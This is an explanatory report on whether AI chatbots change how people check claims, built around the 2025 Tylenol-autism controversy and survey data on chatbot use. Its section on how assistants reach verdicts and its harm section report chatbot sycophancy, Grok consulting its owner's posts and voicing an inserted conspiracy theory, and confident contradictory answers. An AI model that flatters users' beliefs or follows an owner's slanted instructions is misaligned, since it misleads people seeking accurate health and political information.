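# Are AI chatbots changing how the public checks claims about health, science and politics?

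## How people check claims, and what an AI assistant does when asked

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that answer questions in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to generate new text. People ask chatbots for recipes, computer code and company, and some also ask them whether something they have heard is true. Before chatbots existed, people could check a claim with a search engine, a news outlet, a doctor or a professional fact-checker. Observers disagree about whether checking claims with chatbots leaves the public better informed, worse informed or about the same.

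Checking, or verification, means trying to find out whether a claim is true. The survey in the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* covers situations in which someone comes across something important in online news and suspects that it "may be false, misleading, or fake".

In September 2025, many people had reason to check the claim that taking Tylenol in pregnancy causes autism in the child. Tylenol is an American brand of acetaminophen, a common painkiller also known as paracetamol. On 5 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., planned to link the drug to autism. At a news conference on 22 September, President Trump warned pregnant women against taking it.

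### Five routes to an answer

Someone who doubted the claim had at least five places to take it.

| Route | Who chooses the claim | Who judges it | How long it takes | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The person searching | The same person | Seconds for results, minutes of reading | A list of links, often below an AI summary |
| News outlet | Editors | Reporters, with experts | The same day to several weeks | An article |
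| Fact-checking site | Editors and fact-checkers | Fact-checkers, with experts | A day to a week or more | An article with its sources, often with a rating |
| Community Notes | Note writers, prompted by users' requests | Raters who usually disagree | Usually hours, if a note appears at all | A short note under a post |
| AI assistant | The person asking | The model | Seconds to a minute or so | One written answer, with or without links |

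Someone who types "Tylenol autism" into a search engine gets a ranked list of pages and has to decide which to believe. Official sources disagree, and a reader in a hurry could stop at either of the following. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) stated on 24 September that there was no conclusive scientific evidence of a link. The White House, on a page that accuses the Associated Press of misleading the public, asserts that there is "extensive evidence linking Tylenol use to ASD" (autism spectrum disorder).

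At news outlets, editors pick the claim and reporters put it to experts. Kekatos (2025) went through the rumours for ABC News in *Debunking 3 claims about Tylenol*, three weeks after the president's announcement. Outlets also return to a story when the evidence changes. Science News' *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* covers a Hong Kong study, published in June 2026, that used the records of more than 700,000 mother-child pairs. The researchers found no increased risk when they compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, a method that largely rules out the family's genes as the explanation.

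Czopek (2025), *Research doesn’t show using Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism*, appeared on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, ten days after the *Journal*'s report. Czopek interviewed six people by email and listed more than 40 sources. One source is an NBC News explainer published the same day as the *Journal*'s report, so some newsrooms responded much faster. Much of the PolitiFact article explains the difference between association and causation. Some studies find more autism among children whose mothers took the drug, but that doesn't show that the drug caused it, since mothers with a genetic predisposition to autism also tend to have more pain and take more painkillers. Fact-checkers can work faster when they are checking a single remark. PolitiFact published an article the day after Trump said there is "no downside" to avoiding the drug, and rated the claim "Pants on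 Fire", its lowest grade.

Community Notes attaches notes to individual posts on the social network X, so a note on one Tylenol post does not appear on the next. Any user can request a note. When enough requests arrive, the system alerts some of its most successful writers, as *Request a Note* (2025) describes. A contributor then writes a few lines with a link to a source, and other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm looks for agreement among raters who normally disagree. It uses past ratings to estimate where each rater and each note sits on a scale of opinion, then gives much more weight to approval from across the scale than to approval that a shared viewpoint would predict.

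Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes, list three possible results for a note in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026): Currently Rated Helpful, Currently Rated Not Helpful and Needs More Ratings. Only a note with the Helpful status appears under the post for everyone, and it needs about ten ratings to reach that status. X does not edit the notes. Since September 2025 AI programs have also been allowed to propose notes, so the usual description of Community Notes as the work of volunteers is out of date. By June 2026 one of these programs, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of the notes that were displayed, though people still do the rating.

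The need for consensus can keep notes on disputed claims from being shown. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, recalls a vote-rigging rumour in Los Angeles that officials and fact-checkers had disputed. Both people and AI programs wrote notes on it, but none got the ratings needed to appear. X also displays only notes that call a post misleading. If readers doubt a post that correctly explains that doctors recommend acetaminophen for fever in pregnancy, a contributor can write a note confirming it and other contributors can rate the note, but ordinary readers will never see it. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

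An AI assistant will assess almost any claim at any hour. No editor decides whether the claim is worth checking, and nobody reviews the verdict before the user sees it.

In practice the routes overlap. WLRN (2025), a Florida broadcaster, carried PolitiFact's article on its site, so readers there were using a news outlet and a fact-checker at once. On X, the AI note writers work from a queue that includes posts where users have asked "@grok is this true?", and the Community Writer drafts its notes with versions of Grok. An assistant that searches the web for the Tylenol claim may well draw its answer from WHO, Science News and PolitiFact.

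### How an assistant gets from question to verdict

The verdict comes at the end of several operations, and an error can enter at any of them.

The model first takes in the user's words and anything attached, such as a link, a screenshot or, on X, the post above. It then has to work out what the user is disputing, which can be hard. On 24 September 2025 the White House shared a 2017 post in which Tylenol's account said it did not recommend using its products while pregnant. Czopek (2025), in *What to know about Tylenol’s 2017 social media post and pregnancy guidance*, established the same day that the post was genuine but misleading, because the company's other posts from those months told pregnant women to ask a doctor first. If someone asks "is this real?" under that post, the assistant should answer that the post is real but doesn't prove what people were using it to prove. The wording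 of a question can also affect the answer. Assistants tend to go along with what the user seems to believe, a failing that researchers call sycophancy, and a question like "Tylenol causes autism, right?" invites them to agree.

The model then draws on what it learned in training, which stops at some date. A model whose training ended in mid-2025 could draw on the older sibling studies from Sweden, but not on the president's warning or the Hong Kong study. It would also lack the review that Dolan (2026) described in October in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*. In that review, the apparent risks shrank once the reviewers set weaker studies aside. Stored knowledge also comes without page references. The model can merge two studies into one, or produce a detail that no source contains, and the sentence will read as smoothly as a correct one.

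Many assistants can add to this knowledge by searching the web, but they don't always do so. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it "may automatically search" when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves. A medical question that doesn't seem to depend on current information might not trigger a search, even if the evidence changed that week.

When a search does run, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains. Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", issues several related queries at once and gathers results for all of them. For the Tylenol claim, these might include "acetaminophen pregnancy sibling study" and "Tylenol autism warning", which would probably return rather different pages. In its guide for developers, OpenAI distinguishes a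 quick lookup, where the model passes along what the top results contain, from a slower search that the model manages itself. In the slower search, the model can also open a page and look for particular text in it.

The program selects passages from the pages its search returns, which may not include the best source. DiResta, whose bot drafts Community Notes about US elections, found that state and local government sites frequently block automated visitors, so the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an official has already announced. If a rumour is only an hour old, there may be no such reporting yet. The program can also favour the wrong sources. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounts how the AI researcher Simon Willison discovered in July 2025 that Grok was looking up the posts of its owner, Elon Musk, before it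 answered controversial questions. Even when the source is sound, the program may select a misleading passage. PolitiFact's article mentions that some studies found more autism among exposed children and that others did not, so a program that repeats only the first finding misinforms the reader.

Last, the model writes its answer. It has to fit "some studies find an association, the sibling comparisons don't, and nobody has shown a cause" into a few lines, which can easily become "yes, there is a link" or "no, it is completely safe". The answer may not include links, and Grok's replies on X often name no source. Where there are links, they may not support the text beside them. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source. Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that its AI summaries "can and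 will make mistakes", and recommends clicking the links and asking the question in several versions. A reader who follows all this advice does most of the work that a plain list of search results requires.

### Chatbots, AI summaries and public bots

People use AI assistants in three forms. The first is a standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which has its own app or website. The exchange is private, and the user can challenge an answer, ask for a source or add a detail about their own case.

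An AI summary is an answer that a search engine places above its links, whether or not the user wanted one. Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example. Users can't turn them off, but after searching they can apply a filter that shows only plain links. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the summaries as designed to present information supported by top web results, so they draw on current pages, whereas a chatbot may rely on its training data. Google Search also has an AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Google's *AI features and your website* recommends it for nuanced questions and complex comparisons.

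On X, a user can tag the public bot @grok under a post, and its reply appears in the thread, where the post's author and anyone else can read it. That audience changes why people ask. Some want to know the answer, but Wack and Warren (2026) point out in *Fact-check?* that others tag the bot to mock the person who posted.

Researchers usually study one of these forms, and people then quote the result as if it covered "AI" in general. Requests to @grok are the easiest to collect because they are public, but the users and their questions may differ from those in private ChatGPT conversations. Click rates for the links under an AI Overview can't be applied to a chatbot answer that has no links. Accuracy tests run with a chatbot's web search switched off may measure answers of a kind that few users ever see. Brand names add to the confusion, since Grok is both a standalone chatbot and a public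 bot.

### Two ways of being wrong

Wack and Warren call believing a false claim "incorrect acceptance" and doubting a true one "incorrect rejection." In the Tylenol case, incorrect acceptance means believing that science has shown the drug to cause autism. Incorrect rejection means doubting that an untreated fever in pregnancy can harm the baby, a real risk that matters to a pregnant woman with a fever who is deciding whether to take the drug.

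Truth discernment takes both errors into account. It measures how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. In its simplest form, it is the percentage of true claims believed minus the percentage of false claims believed. Take an imaginary person who reads ten true claims and ten false ones:

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Truth discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80 − 40 = 40 points |
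| After learning to spot falsehoods | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80 − 20 = 60 points |
| After growing suspicious of everything | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 50 − 20 = 30 points |

The skilled reader and the suspicious reader have each dropped two false beliefs, so they would score the same if we counted only false beliefs. But the suspicious reader now tells truth from falsehood less well than at the start. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Here that readiness is the number of claims each reader believes out of twenty, which falls from 12 to 10 for the skilled reader and from 12 to 7 for the suspicious one.

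### Checking, news and advice

Someone who asks an AI assistant "My sister says Tylenol causes autism, is that true?" is checking a claim, because they have already heard it and want to know whether it is true. "What did Trump announce about Tylenol?" is a request for news, and "I'm pregnant and have a fever, what can I take?" is a request for advice. A survey that measured only whether people use AI for health information would count all three alike.

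Anyone who treats that total as a measure of checking will overstate how much people check, perhaps by a lot, and will look for the wrong effects. A check can correct a belief or wrongly confirm it, whereas someone asking for the news may have no belief on the matter yet, and good advice depends on facts about the person as well as the drug. It isn't always clear whether a question is a check. The woman with the fever may have heard the rumour and be testing it without mentioning it, and any count of prompts would miss that.

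Surveys about checking also need careful interpretation. The Reuters Institute asked people where they would usually turn if they decided to check something, and it cautions that what people report doesn't always match what they do. The question also doesn't measure how often people check, so someone who uses a chatbot for this only twice a year could truthfully name one.

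## Three views of what AI checking does to the public

People who study AI checking disagree about its effects, and most of their arguments fit one of three views. The limited-change view is that too few people check claims with AI for it to have changed much. The benefit view is that AI checking leaves the public better informed. The harm view is that it leaves the public worse informed, or worse at checking. Few of the researchers and fact-checkers below use these labels for themselves, and several accept parts of more than one view.

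### Limited change

The case for limited change starts with survey figures. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news habits in dozens of countries. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that one person in ten used a chatbot for news in a given week, and one in a hundred called AI their main source.

The next premise is that these users are unusual. Chatbot use is much more common among people who follow the news closely than among those who check it once a day. They most often use a chatbot to ask a follow-up question about a story. Someone who reads two newspapers and then asks ChatGPT to explain a paragraph has added a tool without giving anything up, so the Reuters Institute researchers conclude that AI plays "a complementary role for most users".

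Distrust may also limit how many people use chatbots for news. Most people who don't use them for news don't trust them for it. People who go on social media for other reasons often see news from sources they distrust, but so far using a chatbot for news is a deliberate choice.

Public bots look marginal for other reasons. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied a large sample of requests to @grok on X. Most users tagged the bot only once, and a typical reply got a few dozen views, so few people saw a verdict besides the person who asked for it. Posts that drew more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a displayed Community Note, which suggests that the volunteers carried on much as before. Bobek and colleagues call such bots an "early complementary layer" and not a replacement for crowd checking.

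Even some researchers who think chatbots can do a lot of good doubt that the people who most need them will use them. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, whose experiments are central to the benefit view, thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers in conspiracy theories would choose to talk to a chatbot.

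This argument is weak because it uses survey figures about getting news to draw conclusions about checking claims. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether Tylenol causes autism may not think of that as getting news, and the survey figures would then not include her. The figures also cover only standalone chatbots, not AI summaries. The share of people who check a claim with a search engine or chatbot and get an AI answer could therefore be well above one in ten.

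The evidence on public bots is also early. Bobek and colleagues collected their sample in spring 2025, in the first twelve weeks after X built Grok into its threads, and they warn that it may reflect people trying out a new feature. Neither group of researchers predicts that AI checking will stay small. The Reuters Institute researchers stress how fast it is growing, so their claim that it is small now could soon be out of date.

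### Benefit

Rand and Pennycook, of Cornell University, and Costello, of Carnegie Mellon University, built DebunkBot, a chatbot instructed to argue people out of conspiracy theories. In their experiments, people believed their chosen theory less after a short conversation, and most of the effect remained two months later. Public discussion of generative AI had mostly been about how it spreads misinformation, and Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, welcomed the result as evidence that AI can also reduce false beliefs.

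Rand and his colleagues suspected that people who believe conspiracy theories had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. Rand told MIT Sloan that those reasons "differ from believer to believer", so someone who hasn't heard a particular argument won't be ready to rebut it. Many psychologists had thought instead that conspiracy theories meet an emotional need, so evidence can't change believers' minds. In the Star Tribune's *AI can debunk conspiracy theories better than humans, scientists find*, Pennycook calls the work "the most uplifting research" of his career because it suggests that evidence still matters to people.

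If the evidence has to fit the person, an article is limited because every reader gets the same text. Rand gave The Wall Street Journal the example of people who think the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job because jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. An article about who planned the attacks won't help them. They need to hear that a steel frame can collapse without melting, because steel loses about half its strength at temperatures that the fires in the towers kept up for more than an hour. The believer may then raise one point after another. Few friends or relatives could answer them all, but a model trained on books, research articles and official reports often can. In Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello adds that the model is "tireless" when a conversation turns into an argument.

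Such an answer also arrives within seconds, and it can draw on sources the user couldn't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, found cases where the only debunking of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found it and relayed its contents. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Caulfield says he now prefers to start with AI tools rather than a traditional search engine when he is outside his own field.

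An assistant can also tell people that a claim is true, which professional fact-checkers rarely do and Community Notes can't do publicly. Wack and Warren think this matters because seeing mostly refutations can make people too suspicious. They cite survey experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons lowered belief in false information but also made accurate information seem less credible. In their own study, Grok's clear verdicts on posts were "true" about as often as "false". They argue that Grok addresses doubts about true claims, which the other systems mostly ignore, but they don't argue that it is a good checker. If its answers are right, it could improve truth discernment by raising belief in true claims as well as lowering belief in false ones.

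On this view, people respond to evidence, but it has to address their particular doubt, and an assistant can supply such evidence immediately, whether the claim is true or false. AI checking should therefore leave people better informed, provided that the answers are mostly right and ordinary assistants behave like DebunkBot.

Neither condition is certain. DebunkBot has instructions to argue against the user's belief, but an ordinary assistant does not, and sycophancy may lead it to agree instead. The experiments therefore show what AI can do to a false belief when someone instructs it to argue against that belief. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that information from commercial models is "pretty good" in most of the evaluations he has seen, but that the models also aim to please the user, and that an owner might instruct one not to be accurate or neutral. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault,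 Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which examined ordinary requests on X, describes AI fact-checking as "generally informative although far from perfect".

Caulfield's Turkish example may not carry over to people who ask in other languages. In NPR's English-language test, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Mandarin about the petition. DeepSeek repeated the false figure and cited Russian state media for it. The two chatbots are different programs, so language may not be the only reason their answers differed.

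### Harm

Alex Mahadevan teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation. He trains people to "read laterally", which means leaving a doubtful post to see what reliable sources have published about it. In Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, Mahadevan objects that Grok has the opposite effect, because users stay on X and let the bot check for them.

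A page of search results at least shows that sources disagree, while a single well-written answer can hide the disagreement, and the user may see no reason to look further. A conversational tone may add to this problem. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar, which found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong.

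This would matter less if the answers signalled when to distrust them. A reporter who can't establish the facts can hold the story, but chatbots usually answer anyway. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's 2025 finding that leading chatbots no longer declined any of its test questions. NewsGuard argued that this loss of caution "has had a real cost", above all during breaking news.

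In June 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which studies disinformation, found that Grok had contradicted itself about a fake video of a ruined airport, sometimes within the same minute (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). The researchers could see the contradictions because they had collected hundreds of replies. A user who asked once got one confident reply and had no way of knowing that Grok had told someone else the opposite.

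People may then pass the error on as proof. Dawn's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda that Grok called genuine, referring to scientific expeditions. Many users cited Grok's verdict as evidence that the snake was real.

The next premise concerns who controls the chatbots' answers. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that assistants can give "biased answers after human coders specifically change their instructions". In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about South Africa, in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change. Chatbots can also show bias by not answering. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Chinese chatbots often declined to answer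 questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

Human fact-checkers have this problem too. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) points out that fact-checking is often part of a partisan or state-aligned system. But a biased article stays public, so critics can challenge it in detail. A change to an assistant's instructions can alter a very large number of private answers at once, and outsiders may never see those answers.

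The last step is a possible decline in human fact-checking. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that volunteers submitted far fewer Community Notes from around the time the Grok bot was launched. If people come to treat AI as a substitute, fact-checking sites could also lose readers. The assistants might then get worse, because they depend on this work. DFRLab saw Grok's answers about the airport video improve once a Community Note appeared under it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, saw chatbots correct some of their errors by citing its articles.

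The harm argument is therefore partly a forecast. Even if assistants are fairly accurate today, they may be reducing the human checking that keeps them accurate.

Several of the people who make this case have a stake in it. Full Fact competes with chatbots for readers, and NewsGuard's business is rating the reliability of information. Rand and his colleagues also built the bot whose success they report, though it is free and not for profit. The errors that Full Fact lists are real, but it tested chatbots on claims it was about to write about, many of them misleading images, so its results can't show how often chatbots fail on the questions people usual​ly ask. Full Fact's conclusion is also milder than its examples. It says that chatbots may be a useful starting point but "cannot replace" fact-checkers or human judgement.

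Matthew DeVerna, Filippo Menczer and two colleagues make the narrower claim that fact checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), they showed people political headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. On average, the verdicts did not improve discernment. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

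That last result is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to admit doubt more often, because the admission itself misled people. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old and had little information about recent events. DeVerna and colleagues also write that their findings should not discourage people from exploring the technology.

### Claims that can be true together

The limited-change view is mainly about how many people AI checking reaches, while the benefit and harm views are about how it affects those people. Someone can therefore believe, without contradiction, that AI checks are harmful and that they have done little harm so far.

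Suppose 1,000 people doubt a claim, 100 of them ask a chatbot, and 75 of those 100 end up with the right belief. If only 60 of the 100 would have reached it by their old methods, 15 more people are right because of the chatbot. If 85 would have, 10 more people are wrong because of it. The chatbot is equally accurate in both cases, and in both, anyone who says that little has changed can point to the 900 people who never asked it.

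So we can't tell whether chatbots help without comparing them with what people would otherwise do, and few studies make that comparison. NPR made it for foreign propaganda and found that chatbots failed less often than traditional search results, while AI summaries failed more often.

Some of the disagreement about accuracy also comes from looking at different claims. The argument that AI checking helps the public is based heavily on how AI handles old conspiracy theories, while much of the argument that it does harm is based on how AI handles pictures and rumours that are a few hours old. Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with myths that people have already debunked many times, but struggles with breaking news.

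Both sides also assume that AI verdicts change what people believe, since verdicts with no such effect could neither help nor harm. Stronger evidence that chatbots change minds is good news only if the chatbots are usually right, and it makes their errors more worrying.

Hardly anyone wants AI to work without human checkers. Researchers at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center warn people to be careful with chatbots on political claims, and see the most promise in giving models a curated database of evidence (*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). Fact-checkers are adapting too. Andy Dudfield, who leads Full Fact's work on AI, asks where fact-checks "need to exist" now that millions of people look for answers in chatbots (Nyariki, 2025, *Fact-checking leaders discuss opportunities and pitfalls of AI*). Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, has built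 a chatbot that draws only on its own archive. Renault and colleagues, including Rand, noticed the drop in Community Notes that Glauser reports, so Rand, a leading advocate of AI debunking, helped to supply evidence for the harm view.

### Where the views part

What remains is a set of disagreements that evidence could settle, at least in principle.

1. How many people check claims with AI, once the count includes AI summaries and questions that nobody would call news? The limited-change view needs this number to be small. If it is growing quickly, the view may describe only the past.

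2. What do they ask about? Long-settled questions in science and health suit the benefit view, because good evidence already exists for an assistant to find. Fresh rumours and images suit the harm view.

3. Are the AI's answers better than what the same people would have found without it? A chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time could still be an improvement on a hurried search, and a step down from a doctor.

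4. How much worse are the answers in the first hours of a war or a disaster? Everyone expects some drop in accuracy. They disagree about how large it is, and about whether web search and newer models will remove it.

5. How often do owners change the verdicts, and could outsiders tell? Rand and Holan agree that it can happen. A few scandals prove that it is possible, but measuring how common it is would take repeated tests with the same questions.

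6. What does a verdict do to belief when nobody has told the assistant to debunk anything? A fair test needs true claims as well as false ones, and wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

7. Do people stop at the answer? Mahadevan's objection assumes that they do. Yet when chatbot users open a news source, they are more likely than search users to say that they wanted to verify something, according to the Reuters Institute. That result leaves out everyone who never opens a source.

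8. Are fact-checkers and Community Notes losing readers and contributors because of AI? The timing on X fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since volunteers may have had other reasons to stop. Fact-checkers also lost support for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking partnerships in January 2025, two months before users could tag Grok in a thread.

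## How many people check claims with AI

In early 2025 the Reuters Institute asked roughly 97,000 people in 48 countries and territories where they would usually go to check online news they suspected was false. They could pick several answers. An AI chatbot was picked by 9% (Tobitt, *News trends for 2025*, 2025), and a news source they trusted by 38% (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report*, 2025).

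The Reuters Institute's full *Digital News Report 2025* breaks the answers down by group. The last column of the table covers people who answered "don't know" when asked where they stand politically.

| Where they would check | Everyone | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35 and over | Low education | High education | Unsure of own politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% | 36% | 39% | 29% | 46% | 24% |
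| An official source | 35% | 37% | 34% | 25% | 43% | 24% |
| A search engine | 33% | 33% | 33% | 28% | 37% | 25% |
| A fact-checking site | 25% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 30% | 16% |
| Social media or a video network | 14% | 21% | 12% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| An AI chatbot | 9% | 13% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 5% |

Adults under 35 are nearly twice as likely as older people to name a chatbot. Education makes almost no difference to how likely people are to name one, but people with little formal education are much less likely to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. Chatbots therefore make up a larger share of the sources they name.

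Respondents on the left and right are about equally likely to say they would check a claim with a chatbot. The figure is 11% on the left and 9% or 10% in the centre and on the right. Among the fifth of respondents who can't say where they stand politically, only 5% would ask a chatbot, and 29% don't know where they would go. These results, from early 2025, give little reason to hope that chatbots will reach people whom newspapers and fact-checkers don't.

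The Institute surveys around 2,000 people in each country, so Denmark counts about as much as India in the 9% average. In the same survey, 18% of Indian respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, compared with 3% in the UK. If checking follows a similar pattern, weighting by population could raise the average above 9%. But the survey is online, so it misses people without internet access, and its samples in Kenya and Nigeria lean towards educated English speakers. Both probably push the figure up.

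The figure is also old for this subject. American respondents answered in the weeks after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, before X users could tag Grok in a thread. The Reuters Institute's 2026 chapter on chatbots does not update it. The closest figure in that chapter covers only people who use chatbots for news, 33% of whom ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. The Institute found that this use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

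One person in ten uses a chatbot for news in a given week, so a third of them is about 3% of everyone surveyed. That is well below 9%, but the 9% includes people who would ask a chatbot but haven't yet had a reason to. Asking whether a website is reliable also differs slightly from asking whether its story about Tylenol is true.

### Growth since 2025

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% of respondents in 2025 to 10% in 2026. The Reuters Institute's *Understanding young news audiences at a time of rapid change* reported that about 15% of people aged 18 to 24 used them this way in 2025, compared with 3% of those aged 55 and over. A year later, the figures were 17% and 5%. Use rose most among people aged 25 to 34, by four percentage points.

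The Institute says most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article that relays some of the national figures, reports that weekly use in South Korea doubled from 7% to 14%. Weekly use was well below the average in the UK, at 4%, and the US, at 6%. The UK figure rose one point from the year before, which could easily be chance with about 2,000 respondents.

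The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a clearer rise in the US, where 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

| How often US adults get news from chatbots | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Often | 2% | 3% |
| Sometimes | 7% | 12% |
| Rarely | 16% | 20% |
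| Never | 75% | 65% |

Pew's results and the Reuters Institute's can both be right, because the Institute asks about the past week, while Pew lets people decide what "sometimes" means. Nearly all the growth in Pew's table is among people who sometimes or rarely get news from chatbots, and many of them would not have done so in any given week. In the US, the number of people who use chatbots for news seems to be growing faster than how often they use them. Only 1% of American adults say chatbots are their preferred way of getting news.

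Far more people use chatbots for other purposes than for news. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about four in ten said they used them to search for information. Many people therefore look things up with a chatbot but seldom or never get what they would call news from one, and survey questions about news use will probably miss any checking they do.

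In the 2025 survey, too, slightly more people named a chatbot as a place to check claims (9%) than had used one for news in the past week (7%). The questions aren't strictly comparable, since one is about what people would do and the other about what they did. Still, people who check claims with chatbots shouldn't be treated as a small part of those who get news from them.

Trust may affect how much further use can grow. Worldwide, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. If using a chatbot makes people trust it, distrust should limit use less as more people try one. If people use chatbots because they already trusted them, the remaining non-users may be hard to win over. A one-time survey can't show which explanation is right. Noticing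 mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from using chatbots, since 57% of Americans who ever get news from them say they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

### A worked example from the 2026 midterms

Pew came closer to measuring how many people check claims in its survey of 5,273 American adults on 12–18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% were using chatbots to find information about the elections. The figure was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults, according to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

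Of the people in that 8%, 71% used chatbots to check things they had heard or read elsewhere about candidates or election issues. Only looking up candidates' positions was more common, at 76%. It would be easy to misread the 71% as a share of all Americans, or of all chatbot users. To get the share of all adults, multiply the two percentages:

0.08 × 0.71 = 0.057, or about 6%

Out of every 1,000 adults, 80 used a chatbot for election information, and about 57 of those 80 used it to check something.

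The 71% rests on the answers of only 427 people. Another 427 would have given a slightly different result, and the margin of error indicates how large such chance differences are likely to be. By convention, pollsters choose a margin wide enough to take in the true figure in 95 surveys out of 100. For a simple random sample of n people, and a percentage near 50, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

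With 427 people, that comes to a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Pew's figure is 5.7 points because Pew weights its data, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample resembles the population. Weighting reduces precision, so the 427 people are about as informative as a simple random sample of 300.

The margin of error for the whole sample of 5,273 people is 1.5 points. The subgroup of 427 is about a twelfth of that size, but its margin is nearly four times as wide, not twelve times, because precision depends on the square root of the number of people. Splitting the subgroup further, say by party or region, would soon make the margins too wide to be of much use.

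Among people who used chatbots for election information, the true share who were checking something is probably between 65% and 77%. For all adults, the estimate is about 4% if both percentages are at the bottom of their margins of error and about 7% if both are at the top. Most of that range comes from the margin on the 8%. The 71% applies to so few people that an error of 5.7 points in it would change the estimate for all adults by less than half a point.

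The margin of error covers only random sampling error. Of the panel members Pew approached for this survey, 88% took part, but the response rate is 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting can correct for having too few young people or too many graduates, but it can't fully correct for differences that Pew has no benchmark for. For example, people who agree to join survey panels might be more willing to try new software.

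The wording of a survey question can matter more than any of this. In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults why they used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Of all respondents, 24% chose "fact-checking something I saw online or heard from someone" (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026), about four times the estimate from Pew's figures. The margin of error was 3.4 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Growth over time can't explain it either, because Verasight ran its survey seven months before Pew.

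The most likely reason is that Verasight asked a much broader question. It covered politics in general and set no time limit, so someone who had asked ChatGPT about a tariff once could be counted. Pew counted only people who were using chatbots for information about one set of elections. Verasight also asked people why they used chatbots without first asking whether they did. "I never use chatbots" was one of the possible answers, and 56% chose it. This format may have led some people to give a reason even though they hardly use chatbots for politics.

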